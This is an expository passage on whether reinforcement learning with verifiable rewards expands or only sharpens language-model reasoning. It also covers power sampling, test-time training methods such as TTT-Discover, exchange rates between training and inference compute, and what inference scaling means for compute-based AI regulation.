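Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR at up to 1,024 samples per problem. They used pass@k because a base model that solves a problem only once in hundreds of attempts can still solve it. The maths models were Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also compared models for programming and for problems with pictures.

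With one sample, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the base models. As the number of samples grew, the base models caught up and then usually scored higher. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

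| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised single-sample accuracy by about 3 points but lowered coverage by more than 4 points.

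The run also ended far from the shared target. A model that had learned to condition perfectly on being correct would solve with one sample every problem the base model solves with 256, which is about 69% of the new problems. Six algorithms, trained for a similar time, solved 24% to 28% with one sample.

Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

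By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of samples, because it was trained on solutions that it would hardly ever have written itself.

Among users, the loss of coverage matters only to those who can draw hundreds of samples and check them all. A user who wants one answer is much better off with the trained model. The loss also matters to developers planning further rounds of training, because coverage limits what those rounds can find.

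### Lucky guesses

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k overstates the reasoning ability of base models, which often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The objection has some force on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

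They therefore counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, according to an 8-billion-parameter judge that read each solution several times. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR clearly outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier problem sets, because the base model also found sound solutions within a few samples. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

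Judge errors could bias this result for the base model, by accepting faulty reasoning, or against it, by rejecting sound but untidy reasoning. The lead on AIME remained whether Wen and colleagues required one favourable verdict or all of them, but they compared only one pair of models on these benchmarks.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that base models reach some correct answers by luck, and read some of the solutions themselves. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. So did five of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Luck is less likely to explain their programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the base models' lead on AIME, but not for the whole pattern of results.

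Wen and colleagues also show why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, its average advantage is positive and that of faulty reasoning is negative. But a faulty solution that happens to end in the right number still gets the full reward. In their training run, even after the model was answering easy questions correctly almost every time, many of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

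### Longer training and easier problems first

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL method trains for far longer. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the extra steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve. But after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall. BroRL, the next method, increases the number of sampled answers instead.

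*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice of training problems is at fault. A model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its reach, but it produces no correct samples for them and so gets no training signal. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could help. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of solving a hard problem. A group of 16 samples then has a 0.2% chance of containing a correct one. If practice on easier problems raises the model's chance of solving the hard problem to 5%, the group's chance rises to 56%, and ordinary RLVR can then train the model on that problem.

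This is possible because the shared target describes the best policy for each question separately, whereas training on one question also changes the answers to others. A skill learned on easy problems can therefore make correct answers to a hard problem much more likely than reweighting on that problem alone could within the budget.

### Sampling from a sharpened model

If RLVR mostly makes likely answers more likely, a developer might get the same effect without training. Karan and Du sample from the *power distribution*, which raises the base model's probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

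$$\pi_{\text{power}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)^\alpha.$$

This is the KL-regularised optimum again, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$. It uses no checker, so it can help only to the extent that answers the model assigns high probability tend to be correct.

The usual way to sharpen a model is to lower its *temperature*, which raises the probability of each next token, rather than of the whole response, to a power $\alpha$. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the only solution that starts with opening A, and 0.2 to each of three solutions that start with opening B. It picks A 40% of the time. With $\alpha=2$, lowering the temperature weights A and B in the ratio $0.4^2$ to $0.6^2$, so A drops to 31%. The power distribution weights them in the ratio $0.4^2$ to $3\times0.2^2$, so A rises to 57%. It favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution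 over one that leads to several less likely ones.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible, so Karan and Du use the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random earlier position, and the model rewrites everything after it. The algorithm keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block.

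The table gives accuracy for single answers. GRPO used only maths problems for training, and power sampling used $\alpha=4$.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
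| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on maths and beat it on programming. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, gave most of the gain over ordinary sampling. The Phi result does little to settle the dispute, since training barely improved that model even at maths.

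Generating an answer of $T$ tokens with $N$ rewriting attempts per block of $B$ tokens takes about $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple is 8.84 for maths answers averaging 679 tokens. It grows in proportion to length, so at the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens.

Newer samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by generating many candidates in parallel and weighting them, and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly around tokens where the model is uncertain. Its method is up to 12.6 times faster and scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

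### A few tokens make most of the difference

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested whether training only sharpens a model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then tried to get the same gain from the base model by changing only how it generates text. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised single-sample accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling did not consistently recover any of this. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, better than ordinary sampling but about the same as always taking the most probable token. It also had trouble with long answers, failing to give a final answer in 22% of cases, up from 12%. On the easier MATH-500 it raised scores by 2 to 4 points with three base models, but the trained models were still about 10 points ahead.

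Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. They used the trained model's choice whenever the two disagreed about the most probable next token, and otherwise sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model.

Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later replacements added another 5.2 points. Simply inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%, so the word helps only in the right places.

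Conditioning on correctness would also produce this kind of pattern. Under the shared target, a token's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the chance of success after the token and divided by the chance before it. Tokens that don't affect the outcome keep their probabilities, and only a few decisive ones change much. The fit isn't perfect, because three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

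Power sampling can fail even if RLVR adds no new solutions, because power sampling favours answers to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct. RLVR uses an answer key to favour correct answers. High-probability answers are often correct on easy problems but often wrong on hard ones.

The coverage results agree with those of Yue and colleagues, with one addition. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that Qwen3-4B solved in a separate, larger run.

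| Samples | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

At 256 samples the base model had caught up, but the combination solved 6 percentage points more of the problems than the trained model. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Picking one model for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same single-sample accuracy, reached only 61.5%. One can therefore keep the trained model's better decisions without all of its loss of variety. But running both models at every token takes a lot of compute, and Zhang and colleagues use it to study training, not as a practical way to generate answers.

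The evidence now suggests that, on competition maths, RLVR does more than sharpen a small base model's own preferences, because it also teaches the model which choices lead to correct answers. But nobody has shown that standard runs of ordinary length teach small models to solve many problems that hundreds of samples from the base model would miss. Much larger models with longer and more varied training may behave differently.

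### Training while working on one problem

Developers normally finish training a model before anyone uses it to solve a problem. For a single hard problem with an automatic score, they can also keep training the model while it searches for a solution.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for programs without updating the weights of its language models. The models write programs, a scorer runs them, and the system stores the results. It then builds new prompts from earlier attempts, using hand-designed rules for which programs to show and how to vary them. The prompts improve as the search goes on.

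*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which also updates the weights. It starts from the open model gpt-oss-120b and runs 50 training cycles. In each one, the model writes 512 attempts at the same problem, and training on their scores adjusts a small set of added weights. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

Only the best solution matters here, so the method doesn't maximise the average reward. Its objective for attempts made from a given starting point is

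$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{R(a)/\beta}\big],$$

which favours the highest rewards more strongly as $\beta$ shrinks. (The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this number.) Each attempt gets a weight of $e^{R/\beta}$ divided by the average of that quantity, which is how much more likely the KL-regularised optimum would make it. Training raises the probability of attempts with a weight above 1 and lowers the rest, apart from a small KL penalty.

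Suppose four attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Training for average reward would encourage the last two, because they beat the mean of 0.575. With $\beta=0.05$, the weights are 0.06, 0.06, 0.46 and 3.41, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. A fixed $\beta$ worked badly because improvements get smaller as the search proceeds. The method therefore resets $\beta$ for each starting point so that the weighting moves the policy by a set KL divergence.

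Most attempts start from an earlier solution, so the search can build on its progress. TTT-Discover chooses the starting point with a version of PUCT, the selection rule from AlphaZero. The value of a solution is the highest score of any attempt that started from it, not the average. Higher-ranked solutions have a larger prior, and solutions rarely used as starting points get a bonus.

The table compares its results with the records at the time and with best-of-25,600 from the same model.

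| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix routine on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
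| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The maths entries are bounds on constants that nobody knows exactly, and a computer can easily check each construction. TTT-Discover set new records on four of these five problems, though its margin in the programming contest was tiny. On a second routine for AMD chips, it didn't beat the best human entry.

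Tests on the matrix routine show which parts of the method mattered:

| Earlier attempts | Training | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Not reused | None | 5,352 |
| Not reused | TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 |
| Reused | None | 2,061 |
| Reused | Average reward | 1,986 |
| Reused | TTT-Discover's objective | 1,203 |

Reuse brought the largest improvement and required no training. Training without reuse brought almost no improvement, and training for average reward added little. Only the combination of reuse and the new objective beat the best human's 1,371 microseconds. Each figure is the best result of a search, so it depends partly on luck.

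Comparing TTT-Discover's results with AlphaEvolve's doesn't isolate the effect of training, because AlphaEvolve used older models, from the Gemini 2.0 family. On the Erdős problem, even best-of-25,600 sampling with the newer gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's bound. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore ran OpenEvolve, an open copy of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts as TTT-Discover. OpenEvolve reached only 0.380965 on the Erdős problem. It came close to TTT-Discover on cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells, scoring 0.70 against 0.71 on one data set. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage, however, because its long prompts often left too little room for a complete answer.

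TTT-Discover needs scores that improve gradually. If an attempt can only be right or wrong, and all 25,600 attempts are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from. Scoring must also be fast, since 512 attempts per update are impractical when scoring each one takes an hour of training or simulation.

*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second difficulty. It trains only an advisor, a smaller model that proposes and selects ideas, while a stronger model with frozen weights writes the code. A good idea is then less likely to score badly because of a programming mistake. Early in the search, training compares each attempt with its group's average. Later, when the scores are nearly equal, it rewards each attempt for how much it raises the best score among several. The paper reports better results than the leading frozen-weight search on balancing computing loads, recommending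 items and predicting protein fitness.

Training on the question at hand can also lower accuracy. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) tested five such methods with Qwen2.5-7B on 176 questions from eight areas. One method, SEAL, trains on a supplied document. It raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4% to 47%, but lowered accuracy on maths from 53% to 16%.

Lu and Kankanhalli trained a policy to decide, for each question, whether to answer directly, train first with one of several methods, or reuse weights from an earlier question. Average accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.0%, compared with 33.5% for the best single method applied to every question. They deliberately chose mostly questions on which such training helps, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

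## Trading inference compute against training compute

A developer who wants better answers can train a stronger model or let the existing one compute for longer on each question. Each can partly replace the other, but training happens once and improves every later answer, while the extra inference compute is needed again for every question.

### How to measure an exchange rate

Researchers train several models with different amounts of compute, run each one with several inference budgets, and look for pairs of training and inference budgets that produce the same score. Suppose one model solves 60% of a test with 15 samples per question, and another, trained with ten times as much compute, solves 60% with a single sample. At that score, ten times the training compute replaces 15 times the inference compute. On a chart with logarithmic axes, all the pairs with the same score form a curve,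 and its slope gives the rate at which one kind of compute replaces the other. The curve is typically L-shaped, because towards either end, adding more of one kind no longer reduces the amount needed of the other.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such curves for Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He rated the snapshots by having them play one another, on a scale where perfect play is zero. Every search tree had 64 nodes during training. Jones then reran some of the 9×9 snapshots with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

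Each snapshot's strength followed an S-curve as its search grew, rising steeply and then flattening. Across snapshots, ten times more training compute cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node. Jones was surprised that training and search were so interchangeable. He suggests the reason is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

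He also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Best-of-N gives the same figure. If one player draws 2N random numbers and the other draws N, the first player has the highest number two-thirds of the time.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute varies, even within Hex. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) repeated and extended the experiment. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of ten required about 40 times as much search. Near perfect play, training compute became less effective than search, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

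The rate compares multiples, and the underlying amounts are very unequal. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, running a model once, which for a language model produces one token, takes about the square root of its training compute, or $10^{12}$ FLOP for a model trained with $10^{24}$. If Jones's rate applied to that model, ten times the training would add $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP once, while 15 times the inference would add $1.4\times10^{13}$ for every token of ordinary output. The extra training would use less compute in total after about 640 billion tokens. (This assumes that the training goes into more data rather than a bigger model, so that each token takes no more compute than before.)

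For language models of GPT-4's generation, Epoch AI expected rates that depended on the task:

| Kind of task | Inference compute multiplied by | Training compute divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 | about 10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 | about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

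Epoch AI had seen the result in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics, where a checker can pick out one correct answer among a million.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared inference compute with training compute using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition maths problems. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. For each level, they chose the best way to spend a given inference budget, either on revising answers or on searching with a process reward model. They compared the results with those of a model with about 14 times as many parameters, which gave one answer without search.

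A fair comparison has to give both models the same total compute. If the small model has $N$ parameters, training takes $6ND_{\text{train}}$ FLOP and ordinary use takes $2ND_{\text{use}}$, where $D$ counts tokens. A model $M$ times larger multiplies both by $M$. If the small model spends that whole difference on inference, it can multiply its inference compute by

$$M+3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}.$$

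With $M=14$, the allowance depends heavily on how much people use the model:

| Tokens generated in use, per training token | Small model's inference compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

With light use, the small model with extra inference compute generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on fairly hard ones. With heavy use, it kept its advantage only on the easier questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little at any budget, so training the larger model was the better use of compute.

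Several choices in the experiment favour the small model. The larger model ran without search and trained on the same amount of data as the small one, which isn't the best use of 14 times the compute. The compute budgets also leave out the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

Six months later, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters, using the best search method for each case, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. It also reported that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best method varied with the language model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Part of such a gain comes from the reward model, which also takes compute to train.

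Two theoretical papers help explain when extra inference compute is more useful than extra training compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a model simple enough to solve exactly, that extra samples help more than extra training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies how to split a fixed compute budget when the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$ with $k$ samples. Training raises $b$ because it leaves fewer problems that the model almost never solves. The higher $b$ is, the fewer extra samples it takes to halve the failure rate. It is therefore best to keep training until $b$ stops rising and to use more compute on samples after that.

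### More recent exchange rates

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores across many models. On GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, and those trained with about $10^{25}$ used 111,300. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, close to Jones's 15. That is 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), not the 1.4 reported in the paper. The gap in inference compute is smaller if the less-trained models also use less compute per token. The models come from different companies and dates, so the ones with more training may have had other advantages too.

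A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained five times as much from each extra token. But on tau2-bench, where agents deal with customers, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model makes better use of extra tokens on harder and longer tasks, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' results on their hardest questions.

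A model can also use extra inference compute on each token by running the same layers more than once. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compared a looped 0.8-billion-parameter model with an ordinary copy. After 5 billion training tokens, the ordinary copy needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped one. Looping raised training compute by a factor of 1.16, so the benefit roughly offset the extra training compute, but not the extra compute for every token the model would later generate.

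### How far effort settings raise the score

Companies now let users choose how long a model reasons. The table shows how this choice affects the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The first column of scores, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The others, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, give results on a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while in the other setup it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

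| Reasoning effort | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to medium adds 9 points on the index, and all the higher settings together add 5. The cost per task rises from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and most of the improvement comes well before the cost reaches that maximum. In the games, a little reasoning was worse than none, but the standard score keeps rising up to the highest setting, although the last two steps add only 4.5 and 3.4 points.

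In the standard setup, the whole test of games cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at low effort ($38,166), contrary to the usual pattern. This is probably because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves. Keeping the hidden reasoning raised the score more than any effort setting did, and brought it so close to 100% that more effort could hardly help. A flat curve of score against effort may therefore mean that the test is too easy, rather than that the model has nothing more to gain from computing.

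A stronger model can also make high effort unnecessary. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, even at medium effort, scored highest among frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose search raises the cost of a query from $0.01 to $1.00, and distilling all of its gains into the model costs $1 million. Each later query then saves $0.99. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule for the break-even volume:

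$$Q^*=\frac{\text{extra training cost}}{\text{saving per query}}=\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{\$0.99}\approx 1.01\text{ million queries}.$$

Distillation rarely recovers the full benefit of search. If a reliable check detects when the distilled model has failed, the developer can run the search only on those queries. Each query then costs $0.01, plus $1.00 if the first answer fails the check.

| Share of queries the distilled model handles | Average cost per query | Break-even volume |
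|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.01 | 1.01 million |
| 80% | $0.21 | 1.27 million |
| 50% | $0.51 | 2.04 million |
| 10% | $0.91 | 11.1 million |

Without such a check, every user gets the distilled model's answer, and the developer has to decide what the lost quality is worth. Suppose the improvement from search is worth $3 per query and distillation keeps 80% of it. Dropping the search then loses $0.60 in quality and saves $0.99 per query. The net gain is $0.39, which recovers the cost of training after 2.6 million queries. If distillation keeps only two-thirds of the improvement, the $1.00 loss exceeds the $0.99 saving, and search is the better choice at any volume.

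The opposite can happen when a better answer is worth little. If the improvement is worth only $0.50 per query, a $0.99 search costs more than it gains. But distilling 80% of the improvement into the model adds $0.40 of value to every query at no extra running cost, which repays the training after 2.5 million queries.

The queries also have to come soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the $1.00 search costs $0.10 in a year, the saving per query shrinks from $0.99 to $0.09.

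Developers make the same calculation when they choose a model's size. A small model trained on extra data takes more compute to train than a larger model of equal quality, but less to generate each token. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, though about 20 per parameter would have been the best ratio if only training compute mattered. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when a model will generate several samples per question, the best choice shifts further towards small models trained on more data.

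### Search as a source of training data

In January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, one commentator argued that search is mainly useful for making training data. On this view, search raises a model's score immediately, but the gains soon level off, and after that a better model helps more than a longer search. The example is chess, where a computer can easily examine more positions than a grandmaster but has to examine the right ones.

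A developer should therefore use compute-heavy search mostly inside the company. Whenever a model solves a problem, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains, as in expert iteration. Customers would mostly get smaller models distilled from the large ones, and might never see the intermediate versions. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, whose network played at about a professional's level even without search.

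On this argument, studies like that of Snell and colleagues are also a poor guide to long-run strategy. They compare fixed models on average performance, so a small model can do well by solving easy questions with little compute. The hardest questions are often the most valuable, and a developer who is stuck on them can train a new model. Advice to overtrain small models has the same weakness, since a developer could train a large model and distil or prune it.

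Later evidence supports the claim about flattening. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every six-month period he examined. But on most benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked, so better training has replaced some searches and also made longer ones worthwhile.

At first, it was doubtful whether the gains moved into the weights. Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, from October 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the ordinary model it was probably built on. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher on hard maths problems. Letting it write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. On the other two tests, longer reasoning supplied 63% and 92% of the gain. So most of the gain from reinforcement learning still required extra tokens on every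 question.

By September 2026 models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. Its writers had earlier expected this figure to pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks they used. Training on search results could explain the rise, but a larger network or better data could explain it equally well.

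How the companies use compute internally is harder to observe. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list generating synthetic data among the uses of R&D compute outside final training runs, along with experiments and unreleased models. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't show how much compute goes into search.

The argument works best where the success of a search can be checked automatically. Elsewhere, the false positives described earlier end up in the training data, and DeepSeek couldn't make an AlphaZero-style loop work even for mathematics. The argument also gives too little weight to cases where a single answer is the goal. When TTT-Discover spends $500 on one open problem, there are no later queries over which to spread the cost of training.

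### Spending during use and spending during training

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, examined what this choice means for society in his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He starts from a rule of thumb for comparing models:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude}=\text{orders of pre-training}+0.7\times\text{orders of inference}.$$

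Multiplying inference compute by 100 then has the same effect as multiplying training compute by $10^{1.4}$, or about 25. The exponent of 0.7 lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from Jones and from Epoch AI's 2023 report. Jones's factor of 15 implies 0.85, and Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply 0.86, so later evidence supports the rule as a rough average. The rule fails wherever the score has flattened.

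Ord's main point is that training compute and inference compute have different consequences, even though they are interchangeable under the rule. A developer can use extra inference either to answer customers or to produce training data.

| | Extra inference during use | Extra inference during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Recurs with every task | Occurs once, and all later users share it |
| Access | Fewer copies can run, and people who pay more get better answers | Many copies can run cheaply from the first day |
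| Stolen or published weights | Worth less, because running them well is expensive | Worth more, because the weights contain the gain |
| Rules based on training compute | A model below the limit can perform like one above it | The compute counts towards the limit, but outsiders may not know how capable the model is until its release |

If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. That would reduce the immediate effect of the first systems to match human workers, and those systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. The October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds an exception for misuse. Someone who wants only a few dangerous answers can use a lot of inference on each, so stolen weights may still be worth having.

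The prediction about access has partly come true. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. With GPT-6 Astra, a task costs four times as much at maximum effort as at the lowest effort.

These high costs fall quickly, however. Reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell by a factor of three in those eight months, even though the newer model's price per token is higher. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that costs also rise because models take on larger tasks. Spending $50 on a task isn't evidence of wasteful reasoning if it replaces a day of someone's work.

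Ord's scenario for deployment also assumed that models' performance without extra inference would improve only slowly, staying near the level of GPT-4 or, in the revision, GPT-5. Astra's results without written reasoning make that assumption look wrong.

### Limits based on training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a Californian law sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. By Ord's rule, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP needs about 27 times more inference compute to match one at the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more, it would perform like a model trained with roughly $10^{27}$. Ord concluded in his first essay that this could break the approach of regulating models by their training compute.

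Ruiloba Portilla disagrees, because in his data models with more training compute score higher at every token budget, and returns flatten long before inference compute is multiplied by 10,000. He did the work in a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the pattern also appears in the two gpt-oss models. His results are averages over public benchmarks, so they don't settle the case that worried Ord most, in which someone uses an enormous amount of inference compute on a few important tasks. That approach has the best chance of working on programming problems with automatic checks, which also produced Epoch AI's highest exchange rates between training and inference compute.

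In his revision, Ord argues more moderately that inference scaling complicates compute limits without making them useless, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He recommends that regulators test models with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar view emerging among AI governance researchers, who hold that training compute is a useful first filter for choosing which models to examine, but that regulators also need rules for how people run them.
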